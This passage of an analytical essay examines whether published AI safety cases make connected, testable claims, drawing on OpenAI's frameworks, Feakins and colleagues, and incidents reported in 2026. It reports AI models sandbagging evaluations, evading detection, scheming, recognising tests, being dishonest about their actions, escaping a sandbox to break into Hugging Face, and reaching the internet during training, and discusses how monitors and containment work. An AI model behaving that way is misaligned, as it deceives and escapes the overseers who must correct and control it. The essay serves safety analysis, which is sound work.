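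The fault may lie in the measures or in treating unity as a merit. In science there are good reasons to value unity. *Unification and Confirmation*, a paper on the tradition that William Whewell began in 1840, gives the reason that new kinds of phenomena can provide independent tests of a unifying theory. An engineer who explains the failures of both channels by ice in a shared line has a better theory than one who attributes them to coincidence, and she can test it by warming the line. Her theory's unity makes it a better explanation, but it doesn't make the shared line a better design.

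Votsis's measure correctly counts the ice as a connection, but not every connection between the things a safety case describes makes the case better. Combining the probability and joint entailment conditions in one score is also a fault for a safety case, because only joint entailment concerns what the claims contribute to the argument. Watkins's requirement keeps the two conditions separate. The argument for two independent channels meets that requirement because one of its claims is that the failures are unconnected.

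The probability condition can still be useful as a warning. If two claims affect each other's probability and the safety case never mentions a link between them, the author may have overlooked a common cause.

Another weakness of coherence as a standard for safety cases is that purely speculative beliefs can support each other, as Schurz notes. Two untested, optimistic assessments by the same contractor may be highly coherent, because if one is right, the other probably is too. Unification, in his view, requires a few hypotheses to account for many observations and excludes circular support.

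### Can anyone calculate the score?

Votsis says the greatest weakness of his measure is that it is hard to apply in practice. Its probabilities are true frequencies or propensities in the world, rather than anyone's degrees of belief, and even a small hypothesis involves a great many of them. People have limited access to such facts at best. The difficulty is worse for safeguards, because any difference in probability, however small, connects two claims, and no finite number of trials can show that two channels are exactly independent.

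The number of comparisons is another obstacle. A safety case with 100 supporting claims has 4,950 pairs of claims, which a computer could easily check. But there are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide the claims into two groups, and Votsis's full measure also covers consequences of the claims. Schippers and Schurz face a similar problem because they assume that a believer knows everything that follows from her beliefs, and nobody knows everything that follows from a large safety case.

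Votsis replies that he was trying to say what unification is and to fit the clear cases, not to provide a fully workable tool. He adds that people can compare two hypotheses without a complete score, since they often know which parts jointly entail something new. He also suggests that computer simulations with known connections might show when a simpler measure gives similar results. He calls his measure of monstrousness provisional and says he already foresees problems that will require changes.

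His second reply is the most helpful for safety cases, because a reviewer can list each claim's connections, as with the four claims about the vessel, without knowing any probabilities or setting a minimum score.

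## Do the safety arguments published for advanced AI meet the requirement?

Most writing about AI safety cases concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Feakins and colleagues list thirteen documents on the subject from 2024 and 2025, including work by AI companies and by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of such models. None of the research had gone through formal peer review. Many of the documents are sketches or templates that show how someone could argue that a model is safe, but do not make that argument for a particular model.

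For each argument, we can ask what its supporting claims are, what connects them, what they predict together, and what observation would refute that prediction. The verdicts below are new interpretations that the documents' authors might dispute, and they cover only published work. A joint prediction missing from a company's public post may exist in its internal documents.

### Types of claim and what connects them

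*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the parts of AI safety cases into three types of claim (about assertions, constraints and capabilities), five types of argument (including comparative, causal and risk-based), and seven families of evidence (including test results, expert judgement and formal proof). The types overlap, and Lee and colleagues expect real safety cases to mix them.

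A reader can't tell from the types alone whether the parts connect. Both versions of the pressure vessel case consist of plain assertions supported by evidence, but the assertions form a chain in only one of them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that classification alone does not show how to assemble a safety case, and they offer templates for doing so.

Lee and colleagues also explain why AI arguments may be harder to connect than older ones. Aircraft engineers specify what each component should do, so they can divide a claim about the aircraft into claims about its components. A language model's developers discover what it can do after training it, rather than specifying its behaviour line by line, and that behaviour varies with the prompts and tools people give it. A company that builds a product on another company's model may not know when the model changes. Often there is no agreed right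 answer to test against, so a safety case's author argues instead that the AI is no worse than whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues conclude that such arguments depend less on deduction and more on induction and statistics.

This last conclusion needs some care, because a comparative argument can be as well connected as an argument about a valve. Their case study is an AI system that evaluates government tenders. Suppose its safety case claims that the system makes errors no more often than the officials who did the work before, and that those officials made errors on at most 4 tenders in 100. It follows that the system makes errors on at most 4 in 100. Neither claim sets that limit alone, so the pair meets Watkins's requirement. Perhaps nobody ever measured the officials' error rate, but that is a doubt about a premise, and the conclusion still follows from the two claims.

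### "The model cannot do it"

An inability argument is an argument that a model is safe because it cannot cause serious harm, whatever its users ask of it. In 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, published a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. The template uses the CAE notation, and Lee and colleagues credit it with making tests of a model's capabilities a central part of the safety case.

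Feakins and colleagues object to one of its claims, "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", because it rests on evidence with no argument in between. They are right, because the claim is far too broad to rest directly on evidence, as the lowest claims in any safety case do. A test can show that a model failed certain tasks with certain tools, but the safety case needs further claims to get from that result to "no risk".

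Lee and colleagues mention proxies as one way to build such an argument. A proxy is a task that stands in for the real harm, since testers can't let a model attack a real power grid. With proxies, the missing claims might be these:

1. The proxy claim: any model that gives serious help with a real attack is able to do the proxy tasks.
2. The elicitation claim: any model that is able to do the proxy tasks scores above a threshold when testers try it on them.

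These claims have the same form as the claims about the tick. Giving serious help corresponds to the bite, the ability to the hidden microbe, and the high score to the rash. Nobody can observe an ability directly, only what a model does on particular occasions. Together the claims predict that any model that gives serious help with an attack will have scored above the threshold, so a model that scored below it and then gave such help would refute the pair.

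The model's score is a particular fact, so it counts as an initial condition rather than an axiom. The two general claims and a low score together imply that this model will not give serious help. An inability argument written out this way meets the requirement on the strong reading. If the argument omits the two general claims, the reader has to supply the warrant "if this model failed the tests, it poses no risk", which only restates the conclusion.

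An argument that meets the requirement can still rest on false claims, and inability claims are hard to establish against determined opponents. But a reviewer who doubts such an argument can separately investigate whether the proxy tasks leave out some way of helping with an attack and whether the testers failed to elicit the model's best performance.

### A floor where the argument needs a ceiling

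OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has published rules for deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European law, sets out three tiers of capability for each of three risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For example, a model reaches the second biological tier if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Before OpenAI tests a model for deployment, it decides what scores would suggest that the model may have reached a new tier.

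In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI committed not to deploy a model with "High" capability, as defined on its own scale, without safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. If OpenAI wrongly rates a model below "High", it may release the model without having shown that its safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI says that some evaluations can help to rule out a tier, but that passing them does not establish that a model has reached it. This fits the elicitation claim, which is that able models score highly, not that all high scorers are able. But an inability argument requires an upper bound on what a model can do, and OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound, because better tools or prompts may later improve the model's performance.

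The company responds by adding a safety margin. It has also sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model can give serious help with an attack only if it can score at least 60 per cent on a set of tasks with the best tools of the day. Suppose also that better tools will add at most 15 points to any model's score over the next year. Then any model that gives serious help within the year must score at least 45 per cent now, and a model that scores 40 per cent now won't be able to give that help within the year.

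The 15-point margin is itself a claim, and people can refute it without anyone being hurt. If a new tool raises the model's score from 40 to 58 per cent, the score is still below 60, but the 18-point rise exceeds the margin, so the argument has lost one of its premises. As with a safety performance indicator, the developer gets a warning before the top claim fails.

OpenAI's final decision about a tier is harder to analyse because the company calls it "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which can include tests by outside experts. A reviewer who finds a fault in one test can't tell from such a judgement whether the conclusion still holds. But OpenAI also says it documents why it finds a risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. If it does this well, it has said in advance what would count against the argument.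 So the framework allows a testable joint claim, but whether OpenAI has made one about a given model depends on the justification it wrote for that model.

The framework's categories are also connected. The elicitation claim fails if a model deliberately does badly in its tests, an ability that comes under loss of control in the framework. An example in the lowest tier is a model that may subtly underperform when someone instructs it to, and a model in the second tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. Anyone who relies on low scores to show that a model can't help with cyberattacks is therefore also relying on a claim that the model is below the second tier for loss of control. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, so the claim about cyberattacks depends on one that the company regards as provisional.

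### Two hazards and three stages

Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that developers making safety cases for AI tend to test a finished model and argue that it is safe because it did nothing bad. They point out that aerospace engineers consider an engine safe because of the decisions they made while designing it, and that tests such as firing birds at it are only one step in the argument. They want AI developers to argue from the whole life of a system, starting with the choice of training data.

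This is partly a request for more connected claims. The claim that a model gave no help with weapons in its developer's tests supports few predictions beyond similar tests. The claim that models can't give this kind of help if they never see certain material in training applies to other models too, and developers can test it by training some models with the material and some without. But Lee and colleagues' point about specification limits the comparison with engines, because developers know much less about how a training decision affects a model than engineers know about how a blade's thickness affects an engine.

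Feakins and colleagues discuss similar worries from two groups of critics inside the AI field. Dillon Bowen and his colleagues took a safety case to be something a developer confirms once, after which testing can stop. Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and in 2025 he argued that companies should publish risk reports instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Watkins's requirement doesn't favour either format, because it applies to a set of claims whether the conclusion is that a model is safe or that it has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a disaster.

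Their own case study, drawn in GSN, has the top goal "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact". Beneath it are two hazardous events: a model having CBRN capabilities, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing different aims. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each.

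Controlling these two events doesn't imply the joint prediction that there will be no catastrophe, since Feakins and colleagues describe them as two of many. Covering only two is reasonable in an illustration, but a safety case that used the pattern for a real model would need a completeness claim. The claim "every catastrophe comes from one of these two events" wouldn't work, because if the rest of the case implies that there will be no catastrophes, a claim about their causes adds nothing, as with the eliminated hazards of the pressure vessel.

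Claims about events that do happen would be better. For example, an author might claim that every serious incident involves either deception or help with weapons, and that staff can stop both kinds before they cause mass harm. Ordinary incidents could then refute the claim that there are only two kinds. A likely counterexample appeared in September 2026, when OpenAI decided not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was not always honest about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. If pushing ahead caused a serious incident that involved neither deception nor help with weapons, the list would be incomplete.

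The claims about each hazard are better connected. In their CBRN example, Feakins and colleagues start from the fact that developers can't remove every dangerous topic from the training data, so developers train the model with human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because that training is imperfect, developers add another method meant to reduce the harmful answers that remain. Each step addresses the risk that the previous one left, so a reader can see which risk would return if a step failed.

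The example also shows how one hazard can affect another. Training with human feedback may make a model more sycophantic (too ready to agree with its users), and the person responsible for the risk may accept this. A safety case with one branch for weapons and another for deception has no obvious place to record that side effect. Feakins and colleagues object to separate safety cases for stages such as training and deployment, because the stages affect one another. But separate cases could work if each listed what it relied on from the others, as the modules of aircraft safety cases do.

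One of their figures shows why a safety case needs other claims besides a safeguard's success rate. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, that reduced scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, and suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. If a model schemed on 1 per cent of occasions, we would expect it to scheme ten times in 1,000. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the model could access and whether anyone would notice the scheming.

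The word "catastrophic" also needs a definition. Feakins and colleagues quote a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues that sets the threshold at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. OpenAI's governance framework sets it at a contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. An accident that killed 200 people would refute a claim of "no catastrophe" under OpenAI's definition but not under the 2024 paper's. Feakins and colleagues also ask whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only when it could do damage on that scale. One practical reason to count smaller harms too is that they happen more often, which gives people more chances to discover that a claim is false.

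Risk assessments usually combine a harm's probability with its severity. Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of human extinction seems to be infinite, so even a negligible probability of it gives an infinite risk. They recommend the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows someone to stop adding safeguards when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This principle helps people decide, but it makes the top claim harder to refute, because an accident would not show that a further safeguard had been practicable.

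### Guidelines for a training run

*OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the level above High. A safety case for such a model can't rely on the model being unable to cause serious harm, so it has to rely on safeguards. OpenAI now wants safeguards in place during training.

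OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained by rewarding good results. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI does not promise more because, it says, models become complex in new ways at each level of capability, which makes it hard to be as rigorous about them as engineers are about aircraft or nuclear plants.

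This is a good reason to expect large errors in any estimate, but a weaker reason to leave out a joint prediction, because people can state what they expect their safeguards to achieve before they know how likely the safeguards are to achieve it. A developer who doesn't know how often a model will try to escape its test environment can still predict that no attempt will go unnoticed for an hour, and will learn something if one does.

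According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI's technical guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of a model inside or outside the company. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the management guidelines say that several senior managers should review the safety case and that each should be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of training should also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

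Guidelines are recommendations, so they are neither true nor false and can't be the axioms of anything. The simplest way to turn them into claims is to report that the developer followed them. "We checked the training data", "we kept secure records" and "three managers approved the run" would then form a list much like the vessel case about certificates and steel. An author can do better by stating what each guideline is supposed to achieve. Three of them could become these claims:

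1. If the software that grades a model's work can't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, that reasoning remains useful for monitoring.
2. If the reasoning remains useful for monitoring, any serious violation sets off a high-priority alert.
3. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

Together, the claims imply that a run with such graders will pause after any serious violation that nobody responds to. The prediction depends on every claim, so the claims meet the requirement on the strong reading. Testers could check the prediction by staging a violation and ignoring the alert.

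Some of this wording is not OpenAI's. The company recommends hiding the reasoning from graders to keep models from evading the monitors, and it wants an unacknowledged alert to pause the run. But the claim about alerts is a stronger version of its recommendation that monitoring should catch as many violations as possible. The guidelines contain most of what an integrated argument needs, but a developer could follow every one of them and still produce a list of separate claims.

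The vetoes can't be part of this chain, because knowing that a manager approved a run doesn't help predict what the model will do. They are useful because a reviewer who finds a gap in the argument can stop the run. Extra reviewers add little if they all read the same document and miss the same gap. thezvi wasn't sure the whole proposal would be enough, but thought that developers who fully carried it out would be "miles ahead of where we are today".

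### Each layer, or all of them together?

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes four layers of protection, which the company uses to avoid depending on any single safeguard. In July 2026, some of its AI agents (models that act through software tools) escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

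In August, according to Help Net Security, the company described separate roles for three safeguards: alignment makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely, security measures limit what a model can reach, and monitoring helps staff detect and respond to worrying behaviour. Each claim can be tested separately. Testers can count a model's unauthorised actions, try to break out of the sandbox themselves, or stage a violation and see whether anyone notices.

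In the November post, OpenAI also says that at each stage it evaluates "whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". This is a question about the layers together, since the answer could be no even if every layer worked as described. But "sufficient" doesn't specify an outcome, a period or a rate, so an observer wouldn't know what would show that OpenAI had judged wrongly. OpenAI has introduced safety cases as part of its process, and its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, so a testable claim about the combined layers may well exist in internal papers.

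Another statement in the post is harder to refute. OpenAI says that if one layer fails, others "help prevent harm, limit consequences, or alert us so we ...". An accident that follows a layer's failure would not refute this if the accident could have been worse, or if somebody received an alert while it was happening.

An incident in September shows why it matters to choose one outcome in advance. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model reached the live internet during training. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The incident would refute a claim by OpenAI that no model in training would reach the internet, but it would support a claim that a person would look into any such breach within half an hour. Without a claim made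 beforehand, people can accurately describe the incident as either a failure of containment or a success for layered safeguards.

The three roles that OpenAI described in August would fit together well in a joint claim with numbers. The following figures are invented:

- A model attempts a serious violation on at most 1 task in 10,000.
- At most 1 in 100 of those attempts gets out of the sandbox.
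- Staff fail to stop at most 1 in 20 of the attempts that get out before they do harm.

If a model can do harm outside the company in no other way, the chance of such harm on each task is at most

1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 1 in 20 million

The limit depends on all three figures and on the completeness claim, so the set meets the requirement. It doesn't need a claim that the layers fail independently, because each figure applies only to whatever got past the layer before. But this makes the figures harder to measure. A model clever enough to escape a sandbox may also be good at avoiding notice, so both layers could fail for the same reason. If testers measured the monitoring only on clumsy violations, their result would be the wrong figure for the calculation.

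### An hour from concern to pause

Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring raises a concern. If the alert is about a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the company meets both deadlines and staff don't mistake a real violation for a false alarm, it will pause any such violation within 60 minutes after the concern is raised, a limit that neither deadline guarantees alone.

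This comes closer to the linked version of the vessel case than anything else OpenAI has said about its layers, but it has the same kind of gap. The hour starts when the monitoring raises a concern, not when the model does something wrong, just as the valve's two seconds started at the signal. The safety case also needs claims about how soon after a violation the monitoring raises a concern and how long a violation takes to cause harm. If a model could do serious damage in ten minutes, OpenAI could meet both deadlines and still act too late to prevent it.

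The deadlines are also aims and instructions, and an author would have to turn them into claims about what happens. Suppose OpenAI claimed that at most 1 real violation in 20 takes longer than an hour to pause. By the formula for failure-free trials, 59 realistic drills in a row that each finished within the hour would support this claim with 95 per cent confidence. OpenAI's replay of the recorded Hugging Face incident was a partial end-to-end test. Business Today reports that the new monitoring raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point of the original break-in, but a replay can't show whether staff would have stopped the agents.

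This kind of rigour requires extra computing, money and time. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing OpenAI uses for the work it monitors, and that stricter security has caused significant costs and delays to the company's research.

### From one stage to the next

The joint claim has to change during a model's life because OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of the model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. Once employees or customers use the model, the model has wider access, and alignment and system-level controls matter more.

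The company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The evidence about alignment comes largely from the sandbox, so the review needs a warrant that a model which behaves well there will also behave well with more access. The warrant fails if the model can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently when it isn't. In one of the September guidelines, according to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests and set levels at which this would block further progress. A developer who sets such a level specifies in advance what would count against the warrant.

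OpenAI has since proposed that other companies accept limits too. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes a post of 30 November by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, with the first limit depending on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. They suggest measuring models partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and part of their reason for proposing common standards is that these would let a company be cautious without falling behind its rivals.

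A limit like this would require developers to connect two claims that they could otherwise make separately. For example, a developer might claim that models trained with no more than a certain amount of computing power stay below a certain level of capability, and that monitoring catches at least 99% of staged violations by any model below that level. Together, these claims predict how well monitoring will work on a model that nobody has trained yet. If the developer then trained such a model within the computing limit and the monitors missed 10 of the first 100 staged violations, at least one of the claims would almost certainly be false.
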